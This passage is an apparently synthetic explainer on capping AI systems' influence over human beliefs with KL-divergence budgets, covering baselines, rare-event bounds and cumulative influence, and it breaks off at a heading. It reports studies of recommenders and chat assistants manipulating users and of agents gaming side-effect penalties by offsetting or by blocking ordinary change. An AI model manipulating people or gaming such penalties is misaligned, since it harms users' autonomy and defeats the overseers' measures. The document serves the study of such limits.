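# Limits on how much an AI system can influence human beliefs and behaviour

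## Influence, baselines and KL divergence explained

An influence limit is a stated maximum on how far an artificial intelligence (AI) system may change what people believe or do. These systems include chat assistants, automated sales agents and recommender systems, which pick the posts, videos or products a person sees next. To set a limit, a company or regulator needs a way to measure influence, a baseline to compare it against, and a maximum value for that measurement. Most of the mathematics comes from statistics and information theory. The most common quantity is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

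The field has proposals, some theorems and some simulations, but no standard method. No deployed system is known to keep its effect on people under a KL limit.

### Why a numerical limit

Developers train many AI systems on human signals such as approval, clicks and watch time. A system can raise these signals by serving people well or by changing the people themselves. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a recommender whose designers want to benefit its users but leave "benefit" undefined and measure success by time spent on the platform. Content that leaves a user angry, misinformed or addicted can then score well because it holds attention. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a recommender that nudges users into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the hours they have already put in.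 Nobody at the company has to intend this. Longer planning horizons make it easier, since a long sequence of recommendations might addict a person even though no single one can.

Chat assistants raise the same concern. Developers commonly train them to give answers that people rate highly, and people may rate a wrong answer highly because it sounds confident. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that this training may reward models for manipulating users. They also report that many companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI conversations or put AI sales agents on their websites, where the purpose is to change what people buy. Laboratory studies show that talking to an AI system can measurably change people's beliefs, but there is little evidence from outside the laboratory.

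A rule against manipulation needs a definition of manipulation, and nobody has settled on one. A limit on the amount of influence avoids this problem, at least at first, because an auditor could check whether people's choices moved by more than the permitted amount without having to decide whether the system manipulated anyone. But the limit also counts influence that people want. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises for students, which is useful only if it changes what students believe.

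### A patient and two treatments

Consider a patient with a slipped disc who must choose between surgery and physiotherapy. Suppose that among patients like this one, who have read the hospital's leaflet and spoken to a doctor, half choose surgery. The hospital then adds an AI assistant that answers questions about both treatments, and with the assistant 60% of such patients choose surgery. (The figures are invented.)

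A distribution over choices lists the options and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. With the assistant, the distribution P is 0.6 for surgery and 0.4 for physiotherapy. Without the assistant, the distribution Q is 0.5 for each. Influence is the difference between P and Q. The baseline is the comparison case that gives Q, here the leaflet and the doctor.

The size of the influence depends on the baseline as much as on the assistant. If 58% of patients would have chosen surgery after using an ordinary search engine, the same assistant has shifted the rate by two percentage points instead of ten. The patient's own state before the first conversation is a poor baseline, because people change their minds for many reasons unrelated to an AI system.

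Influence on beliefs can be measured in the same way. A patient might put the chance that surgery relieves the pain at 70% after using the assistant, but would have put it at 40% without the assistant. Each estimate defines a probability distribution over whether surgery relieves the pain, so the two can be compared. Influence on beliefs and influence on choices can differ, since a patient may become much more confident in surgery and still choose physiotherapy because surgery would mean time off work.

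Nobody can observe a 60% probability in one patient's single choice. The probabilities have to come from groups of similar patients or from a model that predicts what patients will do, so any claim about influence on one person rests on evidence about others.

The groups must also be comparable. Patients who seek out an assistant may already lean towards surgery, and in a simple comparison of users with non-users, that leaning would look like the assistant's influence. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) uses a standard notation for this distinction. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y when somebody sets X to x, while P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to be x. The two agree only if X and Y have no common cause. In the hospital, the assistant's influence is the difference between patients' choices when the hospital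 switches it on and when the hospital switches it off. Assigning patients at random to the two conditions would give an estimate of both sets of choices.

The simplest measure is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.1, which statisticians call the average causal effect. Janzing and colleagues show how it can miss an influence completely. In their example, Y depends on two independent fair coin flips, X and Z, and equals 1 exactly when the flips differ. Y still equals 1 half the time when X is changed, even though X fully determines Y once Z is known.

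Suppose the hospital's assistant raises the chance of surgery from 50% to 70% among anxious patients and lowers it from 50% to 30% among calm ones, and the two groups are the same size. The hospital's total share of surgery stays at half, so the average effect and any other measure of influence computed from the pooled figures are zero, even though the assistant has changed every patient's chance of surgery by 20 percentage points. A limit on influence therefore has to apply to people in a given situation, because a limit on the population average would allow this case.

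### Computing the divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same options, the KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all the options x. For each option, one divides its probability under P by its probability under Q and takes the logarithm of the ratio. One then averages these logarithms, using the probabilities under P as the weights. In the treatment example the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for surgery and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for physiotherapy, so

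D(P‖Q) = 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020 nats.

Levine explains the formula through surprise. An observer's surprise at an event is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer assigned to it, and the KL divergence is the average extra surprise of an observer who expects Q when P is true. A nurse who still predicts an even split will be more surprised by patients' decisions than a nurse who knows that the split is now 60 to 40, by an average of 0.020 nats per patient.

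KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats, so the assistant's influence is about 0.029 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It is also the KL divergence when a patient moves from a 50% chance of surgery to certainty.

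The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Moving from a 50% baseline to 99% gives 0.637 nats, while moving from a 99% baseline to 50% gives 1.614. Measures of influence usually put the distribution with the AI system first and the baseline second.

Total variation distance is a simpler alternative to KL divergence. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. With only two options, it is the difference between the two probabilities of either option, which is 0.10 here. *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022), a paper on mathematical models of how opinions spread, presents both measures and Pinsker's inequality, under which the KL divergence in nats is at least twice the square of the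 total variation distance. For a shift of 0.10, that minimum is 0.020 nats, almost exactly the actual KL divergence.

| Chance of surgery under the baseline | Chance with the assistant | Total variation distance | KL divergence in nats | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.082 | 0.119 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.49 | 0.637 | 0.919 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
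| 1% | 11% | 0.10 | 0.169 | 0.244 |

Doubling a small shift roughly quadruples the KL divergence, as shown by comparing a shift from 50% to 60% with one from 50% to 70%. A ten-point shift has the same total variation distance wherever it starts, but its KL divergence is about eight times as large from a baseline of 1% as from a baseline of 50%. This may be what a regulator wants, since getting people to do something that almost none of them would have done seems a larger intervention than swaying people who were evenly split. But if no patient would have chosen an option under the baseline, any chance of choosing it with the assistant makes the KL divergence infinite, so an assistant that was the first to mention a good new treatment would exceed every finite limit.

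Neither measure depends on how the change came about. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour by communication. Rational persuasion works through reasons and evidence that the person can assess, while manipulation bypasses, exploits or degrades the person's reasoning. If the share choosing surgery rises from 50% to 60%, the influence is 0.020 nats whether the assistant caused the rise by giving accurate success rates or by exaggerating the danger of waiting.

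### Influence between artificial agents

Researchers have already calculated influence in this way, though between software agents and to encourage it rather than limit it. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play games in which they gather apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. Some agents received an extra reward for influencing others.

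The calculation starts with the action one agent has just chosen and works out the probabilities of another agent's next move. It then repeats this for the other actions the first agent could have taken and averages the probabilities, weighting them by how likely each action was. This average is the baseline, which describes how the second agent would behave if it took no account of the first agent's choice. The reward is the KL divergence between the second agent's actual probabilities and the baseline.

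Groups trained with the influence reward collected more apples in both games. In one run, an agent learned to move only when chasing an apple, so its movements revealed apples outside a neighbour's field of view. Jaques and colleagues grant that an agent could also gain influence in ways that do not help others cooperate.

Turning the reward into a penalty or a cap would be easy in theory, but obtaining the second agent's probabilities would be harder. In the basic version of the experiment, the researchers read these probabilities directly from the agent's program, and in a later version each agent learned a model that predicted what the others would do. A hospital cannot read a patient's probabilities directly, so it would have to estimate them from trials or trust a predictive model, and an error in the model would cause an error in the measured influence.

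### Where a limit can go

The most direct limit applies to the person's response. The hospital would set an influence budget, which is a maximum for the chosen measure of influence per message, per patient or per month. It would then keep the divergence between patients' choices with and without the assistant below that maximum. A budget of 0.02 nats would allow a shift of about ten percentage points from an even split. This approach limits what people care about, but it requires the measurements that are hardest to get.

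A developer can also limit the AI system's output, whose probabilities the model provides directly. *To limit impact, limit KL divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes running a powerful model of unknown safety beside a weaker one believed harmless, and blending their output probabilities so that the result stays within a set KL divergence of the harmless model. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same mathematics to AI systems that support decisions in organisations. Its "deviation budget" describes how far a system's behaviour can move from its baseline in a given context. The vendor's training and policies largely fix that budget, and customers can adjust the system only within it.

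A limit on a model's output also limits its effect on a patient if the patient's choice depends on the model only through the text on the screen, because the choices then cannot differ by more, in KL divergence, than the texts do. The baseline is a patient advised by the harmless model, so this measure leaves out any influence the harmless model has. Developers already commonly use KL penalties when training language models, to keep a model near an earlier version of itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that these penalties would be unreliable for controlling more advanced systems.

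Another option is to limit how much information the system gives the person, for example by capping the number of bits in its answers. This is difficult, as the treatment example in *To limit impact, limit KL divergence* shows. A doctor asks an AI system which of two available drugs to give. The answer needs only one bit, but that is enough to take an undecided patient from 50% to certainty. A cap loose enough to permit any useful answer may therefore leave the system in full control of the choice.

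Finally, developers can alter the training incentive so that changing people no longer raises the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues describe several ways to try this. Developers can restrict the system's actions, penalise influence heavily in the training objective, or train the system against a deliberately inaccurate model of the world in which its outputs have no effect on chosen aspects of the user, such as mood or beliefs. Removing the incentive does not by itself cap influence. The share of patients choosing surgery could still rise to 60% or 90% as a side effect of something else the training rewarded.

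## A KL-divergence budget on people's beliefs and choices

An influence budget on people's responses is the rule

D(P‖Q) ≤ ε

where P is the distribution of a person's responses with the AI system, Q is the distribution under the chosen baseline, and ε is the budget in nats.

The closest idea in the research literature is a penalty for recommender systems that shift users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) estimates how users' preferences would develop under a given recommender and compares this with how they would develop under a random one. Developers can treat a large distance between the two as a warning sign when they evaluate a recommender, or penalize it during training. A KL budget is stricter because it sets a maximum the system may not exceed. The guarantees that come with this maximum need no experiment because they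 follow from theorems about any two distributions, but applying them to real patients requires experiments to estimate P and Q.

### How far a choice can move

Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between P and Q to √(ε/2). For a budget of 0.1 nats this is √0.05, or 0.224, so the system cannot raise or lower the probability of any event by more than 22.4 percentage points. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define total variation as twice the quantity used here, so their version of the inequality has a different constant.

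The permitted shift grows with the square root of the budget, so cutting ε to a quarter only halves the shift. A regulator who wanted to stop an assistant from moving an even split by more than one percentage point would need a budget of about 0.0002 nats. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives the same relation for fine-tuning a model under a KL budget. For small changes, the permitted change in the model's log-probabilities grows with the square root of the budget.

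The bound from Pinsker's inequality does not depend on an event's starting probability. A sharper bound that does depend on it follows from the data-processing inequality, by which summarising or transforming data can never increase the divergence between two distributions. Suppose the assistant changes the shares of patients choosing surgery, physiotherapy and waiting from 50%, 30% and 20% to 60%, 30% and 10%. The KL divergence is 0.040 nats. If the hospital records only whether each patient chose surgery, the divergence falls to 0.020 nats, because the record no longer shows the move away from waiting.

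Any event can be reduced to a yes-or-no record of this kind. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, use this step to prove a family of bounds in statistics. If the event has probability q under the baseline and p with the AI system, then

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ D(P‖Q) ≤ ε.

To find the highest probability the budget permits, we fix q and increase p until the left-hand side reaches ε. The results for a budget of 0.1 nats are as follows.

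| Probability under the baseline | Highest probability by Pinsker's inequality | Highest probability by the exact bound | Largest increase, as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.4% | 72.0% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 32.4% | 25.7% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 23.4% | 8.1% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 22.5% | 3.7% | 37 |
| 1 in a million | 22.4% | 1.2% | 11,900 |

The exact bound cannot be tightened, because a system can reach it by multiplying the probability of every outcome inside the event by p/q and that of every outcome outside it by (1 − p)/(1 − q). This leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged, so the system uses its whole budget to change the probability of the event.

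Gerchinovitz and colleagues also describe a version for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a patient's stated confidence in surgery or the share of savings that a customer puts into a risky fund. If customers would put an average of 10% of their savings into the fund under the baseline, a budget of 0.1 nats keeps the average with the AI system below 25.7%.

If every patient's choice stays within the budget, so does the pooled choice of all patients, because pooling cannot raise the divergence above the average of the individual divergences. However, the pooled choice can stay within the budget even when individual choices exceed it. In the earlier case of anxious and calm patients, the divergence was 0.082 nats for each patient but zero for the pooled choices.

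### Rare outcomes

The last row of the table shows the most serious weakness of a KL budget. Suppose one patient in a million would refuse life-saving treatment under the baseline. With a budget of 0.1 nats per patient, an assistant could cause about 11,900 refusals among a million patients and stay within the limit.

For small probabilities, the left-hand side of the exact bound is close to

p [ln(p/q) − 1].

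For the one-in-a-million event, the maximum permitted p is 0.0119, about 11,900 times q. The logarithm of that ratio is 9.4, so the formula gives 0.0119 × 8.4, or 0.1 nats. The event's rarity enters the formula only through the logarithm, which grows slowly. An event with a baseline probability of one in a trillion is a million times rarer, but the same budget allows its probability to rise to 0.0047, only about two and a half times lower than 0.0119.

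Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a cruder limit that one can calculate without solving an equation:

p ≤ (ε + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

For an event with a baseline probability of one in a million, this limit is 5.7%. At the same budget, the limit would halve only if the baseline probability fell to one in a trillion, which is the square of one in a million.

A smaller budget helps, but it also restricts ordinary advice. To keep the probability of a one-in-a-million event from rising above one in 100,000, the regulator would have to set ε at about 0.000014 nats. The assistant could then shift an evenly split choice between surgery and physiotherapy by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so it would be of little use to patients who wanted advice.

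Engineers and financial analysts face the same difficulty when they ask how wrong a model might be about rare failures. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, trace it to the KL divergence being an average of log-ratios, which can stay small even when the ratio for one rare outcome is huge. Bounding the error on rare events requires control over the whole spread of the log-ratios, so they use the Rényi divergences, a family of measures in which order 1 is the KL divergence and higher orders give more weight to large ratios.

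The order-2 divergence averages the ratios P(x)/Q(x) and then takes the logarithm, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios. With a budget of 0.1 at order 2, an event's probability can rise from 50% to 66%, or from one in a million to about 325 in a million. The second increase is still large, but the KL budget permits a rise to 11,900 in a million.

In their comparisons, Birrell and colleagues find that KL bounds work better for ordinary events and Rényi bounds for sufficiently rare ones. They recommend calculating both and using the tighter, which adds little work. A regulator could likewise impose a budget of each kind. The baseline would still be hard to establish. In one of Birrell and colleagues' examples, a set of failure times for 124 lithium-ion batteries includes too few very early failures to estimate their probability well. A hospital's records of a few hundred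 patients would be even less useful for estimating the probability of an event that happens once in a million cases.

### Maximum divergence and differential privacy

The maximum divergence, the highest-order member of the Rényi family, is the logarithm of the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x) over all outcomes. With a budget of 0.1, no event can become more than e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 times as likely with the AI system as under the baseline. A 50% event can rise to at most 55.3%, a 1% event to 1.1%, and a one-in-a-million event to 1.1 in a million.

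The comparison is a little unfair, because a budget of 0.1 is much stricter for maximum divergence than for KL divergence. It is fairer to compare a maximum divergence of 0.364 with a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, since both let the probability of an event rise from 50% to 72%. A one-in-a-million event can then rise to 1.4 in a million under the maximum-divergence budget and to 11,900 in a million under the KL budget.

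Maximum divergence also underlies differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics from personal data. In its strict form, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, up or down. An observer can therefore learn very little about whether a given person was in the data. The same condition on influence would make it hard to tell from a patient's decision whether they had used the assistant.

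The limit on decreases matters because a KL budget can allow an assistant to eliminate a choice entirely. Suppose 9% of patients would ask for a second opinion under the baseline, and the assistant persuades all of them not to. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution P from the baseline Q is −ln 0.91, or 0.094 nats, so a budget of 0.1 nats permits this. Van Erven and Harremoës show that Rényi divergence has the same value at every order when one distribution is the other with some outcomes ruled out. The maximum divergence of P from Q is therefore also 0.094 nats, and a budget of 0.1 nats on it alone would permit this too.

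*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) bounds changes in an event's probability in both directions. The maximum divergence of P from Q limits how far any event's probability can rise, and the maximum divergence of Q from P limits how far it can fall. With a budget of 0.1 on each divergence, the share asking for a second opinion could not fall from 9% to below 8.1%.

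A statistics office can meet the standard by adding random noise to its published figures until the limit holds. A hospital can't adjust patients' decisions this way, so it could only change the assistant or keep the assistant's text close to a trusted model's.

Maximum divergence also has a drawback, because it limits rare good choices as tightly as rare bad ones. If 1% of patients would find the right specialist on their own, an assistant with a maximum-divergence budget of 0.1 could raise that share only to 1.1%. A KL budget of the same size would allow 8.1%.

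The choice of measure matters for a cap on influence because it determines which changes are allowed. It matters less to researchers who model influence without capping it. Jaques and colleagues rewarded software agents for influencing one another, and their results held up when they replaced KL divergence with other measures. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), a mathematical model of how AI systems affect a society's beliefs, uses KL divergence partly because it fits the way statistical models learn, and finds that its overall results do not depend on that choice.

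### The order of the two distributions

A KL budget can limit D(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of a person's choices with the AI system's influence and Q is the distribution without it. If a patient has never heard of a treatment, their probability of choosing it under Q is zero. An assistant that gives them any chance of choosing it makes the divergence infinite, which exceeds every finite budget.

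Real baselines are rarely exactly zero, since a few patients might learn of the treatment from a friend or a newspaper. If one in a million patients would have chosen it anyway and half choose it after talking to the assistant, the divergence is 6.2 nats, which is 62 times a budget of 0.1. With a baseline of one in a billion, the divergence is 9.7 nats. An assistant that told patients only about treatments they already knew would not cause such large divergences.

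Reversing the order removes this obstacle, because D(Q‖P) averages over what patients would have done under the baseline, and hardly any of them would have chosen the unknown treatment. Raising its share from one in a million to one half then gives a divergence of 0.693 nats, and the divergence would still be 0.693, rather than infinite, if the baseline were exactly zero. That exceeds a budget of 0.1, but a smaller rise would fit.

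The reversed order has two drawbacks. The divergence becomes infinite whenever the system eliminates a choice that somebody would have made, whereas in the usual order this can use little of the budget. This may be an advantage for the second opinions, but an assistant that persuaded every patient to stop taking a dangerous herbal remedy would also exceed any budget. The reversed order also protects people less well from rare harms. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million event could rise to 9.5%, compared with 1.2% in the usual order.

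The same infinite values arise in economists' and computer scientists' models of human decision-making. Some of these models use KL divergence to measure the mental effort a person needs to depart from prior inclinations, so an action the person was never inclined to take would require infinite effort. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) illustrates such cases and proposes using the Wasserstein distance instead. This distance multiplies the amount of probability that moves by how far it moves, so a new option requires finite effort. To use it in an influence limit, a regulator would first have to decide how far apart surgery, physiotherapy and the new treatment are.

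### Many messages to one person

People rarely receive a single message from an AI system. The chain rule for KL divergence shows how influence builds up. For two responses X and Y, such as what a patient thinks after a first conversation and what the patient decides after a second,

D(P(X,Y)‖Q(X,Y)) = D(P(X)‖Q(X)) + average of D(P(Y|x)‖Q(Y|x)),

where the average runs over the values x that occur with the AI system. The rule holds because the probability of two responses is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

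*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses the rule in training agents to cope with changes in their environment. An imagined adversary makes the agent's task harder, subject to a single KL budget. The paper shows that this budget divides exactly into two parts, one for changing which environment the agent meets and one for changing what happens there. If the limits on the two parts add up to no more than the budget, the adversary stays within it.

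A sequence of messages works the same way. Suppose each message may change a patient's next response by at most 0.001 nats, regardless of earlier messages. One message can then move an even split by 2.2 percentage points. After 100 messages the total is 0.1 nats, and the probability of surgery can reach 72%; after 400 it can reach 91%. After about 700 messages the total passes 0.693 nats, the divergence between an even split and certainty, and the budget no longer limits the choice. A patient who exchanged 20 messages a day with the assistant would reach this point in five weeks.

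Firmer inclinations take longer to overturn. *Behavioural feasible set* calculates how large a budget an AI system needs to stop favouring its usual recommendation. Bringing a 90% probability down to an even split requires 0.51 nats, a 99% probability 1.61, and a 99.9% probability 2.76. The same figures apply to people. At 0.001 nats per message, it would take at least about 1,600 messages to bring a patient's 99% chance of choosing physiotherapy down to 50%.

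The running total is an upper limit, and actual influence may be much smaller. An assistant that pushed a patient towards surgery in one message and towards physiotherapy in the next would use up its budget without changing the final decision. The running total is still a tighter limit than the hospital would get by adding up the largest possible shift from each message. With that method, at 2.2 percentage points per message, the guarantee for an even split would run out after 23 messages instead of about 700.

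A limit per message is therefore weak protection against a system that people use every day. A monthly limit protects people for longer, but a budget of 0.1 nats a month still leaves an even choice unprotected after seven months. Only a total budget for each person and decision gives a lasting guarantee. If the hospital divided 0.1 nats equally over 700 messages, each message could move an even split by about 0.8 of a percentage point. Once the assistant had used up the total, it would have to return the patient to the baseline, which in practice might mean switching itself off.

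### Small shifts in many people

The chain rule also applies across people. When people decide independently, the conditional term no longer depends on what others have done, and the divergences simply add up. Consider an election in which 10 million voters use the same AI system and each would vote for candidate A with a probability of 50%. The system raises this to 51%. For each voter the divergence is

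0.51 ln 1.02 + 0.49 ln 0.98 ≈ 0.0002 nats,

which is 500 times smaller than a budget of 0.1. The expected result is 100,000 extra votes for A and 100,000 fewer for the opponent, which gives A a lead of 200,000. With independent voters, chance alone would typically move A's total by about 1,600 votes.

If the system used the full 0.1 nats on every voter, it could raise each voter's probability of choosing candidate A to 72% and win A about 2.2 million extra votes. A per-person limit cannot prevent this, because it does not depend on how many people the system reaches.

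A regulator could instead limit the total KL divergence across the whole population. Shifting 10 million voters from 50% to 51% uses 2,000 nats. Winning the same 100,000 votes by making 200,000 undecided voters certain to choose A would use about 139,000 nats, or 69 times as much. Influencing everybody slightly therefore uses much less of the budget for the same effect on an election, and it is also harder for any one voter to notice.

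A budget of 0.1 nats for the whole electorate would be strict enough. It would allow at most about 700 extra votes, which is less than the usual effect of chance. But each voter's share would be one hundred-millionth of a nat. An assistant could hardly tell 10 million people the date of the election without exceeding the budget, since even a small rise in turnout would count. The calculation also assumes that voters decide independently. Friends and relatives talk to each other, so the system's effect on one voter can reach others, and the regulator would have to measure the divergence of the whole pattern of votes.

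### Direction, means and stakes

A KL budget measures the size of a change in people's responses, not whether the change is an improvement. Moving the share of patients who choose surgery from 50% to either 60% or 40% uses 0.020 nats. The budget protects firm beliefs most, whether or not they are true. If 90% of patients would otherwise wrongly believe that weeks of bed rest cure a slipped disc, an assistant with a budget of 0.1 nats could reduce that share only to 74%. The same budget would let it raise belief in a false claim from 50% to 72%.

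*AI Contagion in Social Networks* accounts for the direction of a change in beliefs by measuring how far beliefs are from the truth. It defines this distance as the KL divergence between a given distribution of beliefs and the nearest distribution consistent with the truth. Under a limit on this distance, correcting the error about bed rest would reduce the measured distortion instead of using up a budget. Somebody would first have to establish the truth, which may be possible for bed rest, but the choice between two reasonable treatments often has no single right answer.

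The formula also leaves out how the system influences people. Jaques and colleagues give a reason to think that influence through messages is usually helpful, at least among their software agents. The receiving agent learns only from its own reward and can ignore messages, so they can keep changing its behaviour only if they contain useful information. This argument depends on the receiver playing the game many times and learning which messages to trust. A patient may decide to have back surgery only once, and so has little chance to discover that the assistant exaggerated the danger of waiting.

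The measure also doesn't account for what is at stake. Patients with a slipped disc who develop numbness and lose control of their bladder need emergency care. Suppose only 1% of them would go to hospital that night on their own. An assistant that recognised the symptoms and sent them all would use 4.6 nats per patient, 46 times the budget of 0.1. *Behavioural feasible set* describes a similar conflict for AI systems that advise organisations, where a limit that prevents harmful recommendations also rules out some legitimate ones. A hospital could set different budgets for different decisions, with a very small one for refusing life-saving treatment and no limit for seeking emergency care. Its staff would then have to judge which outcomes are grave and which advice is good, which they would not have to do under a single cap on the amount of influence.

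## The baseline: influence compared with what

The choice of baseline can decide whether a system stays within its influence budget. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write that anyone who says an AI system influenced a person must answer "relative to what?" Their baseline is how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had taken no action. They represent this as a probability distribution over whole sequences of preferences and count any change to that distribution as influence.

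Inaction is only one possible baseline. The table below applies six baselines to two systems. The first is the hospital's assistant. When patients use it, 60% choose surgery. The second is a news service whose recommender picks stories. On Tuesday the city announces that its main bridge will close for repairs, and by Wednesday 90% of the service's subscribers know about the closure. All the figures are invented.

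| Baseline | Would choose surgery | Assistant's influence in nats | Would know about the bridge | News service's influence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's state before exposure | 30% | 0.192 | 10% | 1.758 |
| No AI system | 50% | 0.020 | 70% | 0.116 |
| A silent AI system | 45% | 0.045 | 50% | 0.368 |
| Randomly chosen content | 52% | 0.013 | 60% | 0.226 |
| A human adviser or editor | 70% | 0.023 | 85% | 0.011 |
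| Content the person agreed to see | 55% | 0.005 | 90% | 0 |

The news service would exceed a budget of 0.1 nats under four of the six baselines, and the assistant would exceed it under one. The baseline can also change the direction of the influence. The assistant raises the share of people choosing surgery by ten percentage points compared with no AI system, but lowers it by ten points compared with a specialist nurse.

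### The person's state before exposure

This baseline is the easiest to estimate, because a company needs only two surveys of the same people and no control group. However, it counts every change between the surveys as the system's influence, even when patients become keener on surgery because their pain got worse.

The news service does even worse, because its purpose is to change what people know. Carroll and colleagues make this objection in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, using the example of a news recommender that keeps people informed.

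The same baseline misses influence that stops people from changing. Suppose a patient would have come to prefer physiotherapy as the pain eased, but the assistant keeps the patient set on surgery. The patient gives the same answer in both surveys, so the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem with training a system to satisfy a person's initial preferences. If the person starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system does best by continuing to show them conspiracy content and winning them back if they lose interest.

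A system trained to stay close to a starting state can learn to prevent changes it didn't cause. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a customer. A software agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. When the researchers added a penalty for departures from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt so that the customer could not eat it. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, rejects the starting-state baseline because it gives agents a reason to prevent ordinary change. An assistant trained this way might discourage patients from talking to their doctors.

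### No AI system and a silent one

A comparison with the no-AI baseline includes all the effects of introducing the system, even indirect ones such as patients asking their doctors fewer questions. A hospital could estimate these effects by giving the assistant to a random half of its patients and comparing them with the rest. For the news service, the baseline is what subscribers would otherwise learn from television, friends and other websites.

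The main weakness of a no-intervention baseline is that it accepts whatever would have happened anyway. If a hospital's leaflet exaggerates the benefits of surgery, an assistant that repeats the leaflet has no measured influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider this baseline suitable for limiting manipulation but insufficient where people already face harm, such as addiction or discrimination. A patient who is becoming dependent on painkillers, for example, needs an assistant that helps change that.

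A silent system is one that people can open but that gives them nothing. Krakovna and colleagues mention both versions of inaction, an agent that nobody ever switches on and an agent that always takes a "do nothing" action. In their simulations the two have the same effect, but with people they can differ. A patient who writes to a silent assistant may wait for an answer instead of calling the doctor, and subscribers who open an empty news app may assume that nothing has happened. This is why only 50% know about the bridge in the silent case, compared with 70% without the app.

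The silent baseline, in which people have the app but get no replies, separates the effect of the replies' content from the effect of having the app. A company could estimate it by withholding replies from randomly chosen users, though a hospital could hardly withhold them from sick patients. This baseline also misses any influence the app has by drawing people away from other sources.

The company must also decide when the silence begins. If it begins on the first day, a system trained against this baseline may try to undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and give the example of an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent keeps receiving penalties while the vase is intact. Its best strategy is to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Likewise,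 an assistant that persuaded a patient to go to hospital would have a reason to persuade the patient to leave.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. The penalty for a change then applies only once. However, a simple version of this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase breaks only later, when the baseline already includes a vase on the belt. They therefore simulate what would happen next with and without the latest action, assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards.

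For the hospital, this means comparing a forecast of the patient's decision after the latest message with a forecast in which that message was never sent. Each term in the chain rule for KL divergence makes the same kind of comparison, taking the earlier conversation as given. The hospital would still need a running total, because a baseline that is reset with every message already includes the effects of earlier messages.

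Forecasts like these need a distribution of outcomes. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing side effects, runs each environment many times without the agent's actions and uses all the results as the baseline, because chance can make any single run misleading. A hospital can't rerun a patient's case this way, so it has to compare different patients.

### A random recommender and natural shifts

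A news feed has to show something, so "no recommender" is hard to define for a service with thousands of stories. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, is a detailed attempt to solve this problem. The researchers imagine users who can see and consider all the available content and who fully control how their own preferences develop. No such users exist, so the researchers approximate this case with a recommender that picks content at random. They call the resulting changes in preferences natural shifts.

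A random feed removes the algorithm's choices but not those of the people who supplied the content. If surgeons wrote most of the pages in a hospital's library, randomly chosen pages would favour surgery. A random news feed also makes important stories hard to find, so a news service that puts them first counts as influencing its readers when the random feed is the baseline.

Random feeds may also bore people enough that they leave. The researchers admit that their simulation is unrealistic in making users choose something from every list. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead models users who cut back their use of a platform to control the drift in their opinions. A company that compares a real feed with a random one must therefore decide whether to hold the time people spend on the feed constant.

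#### How the method works

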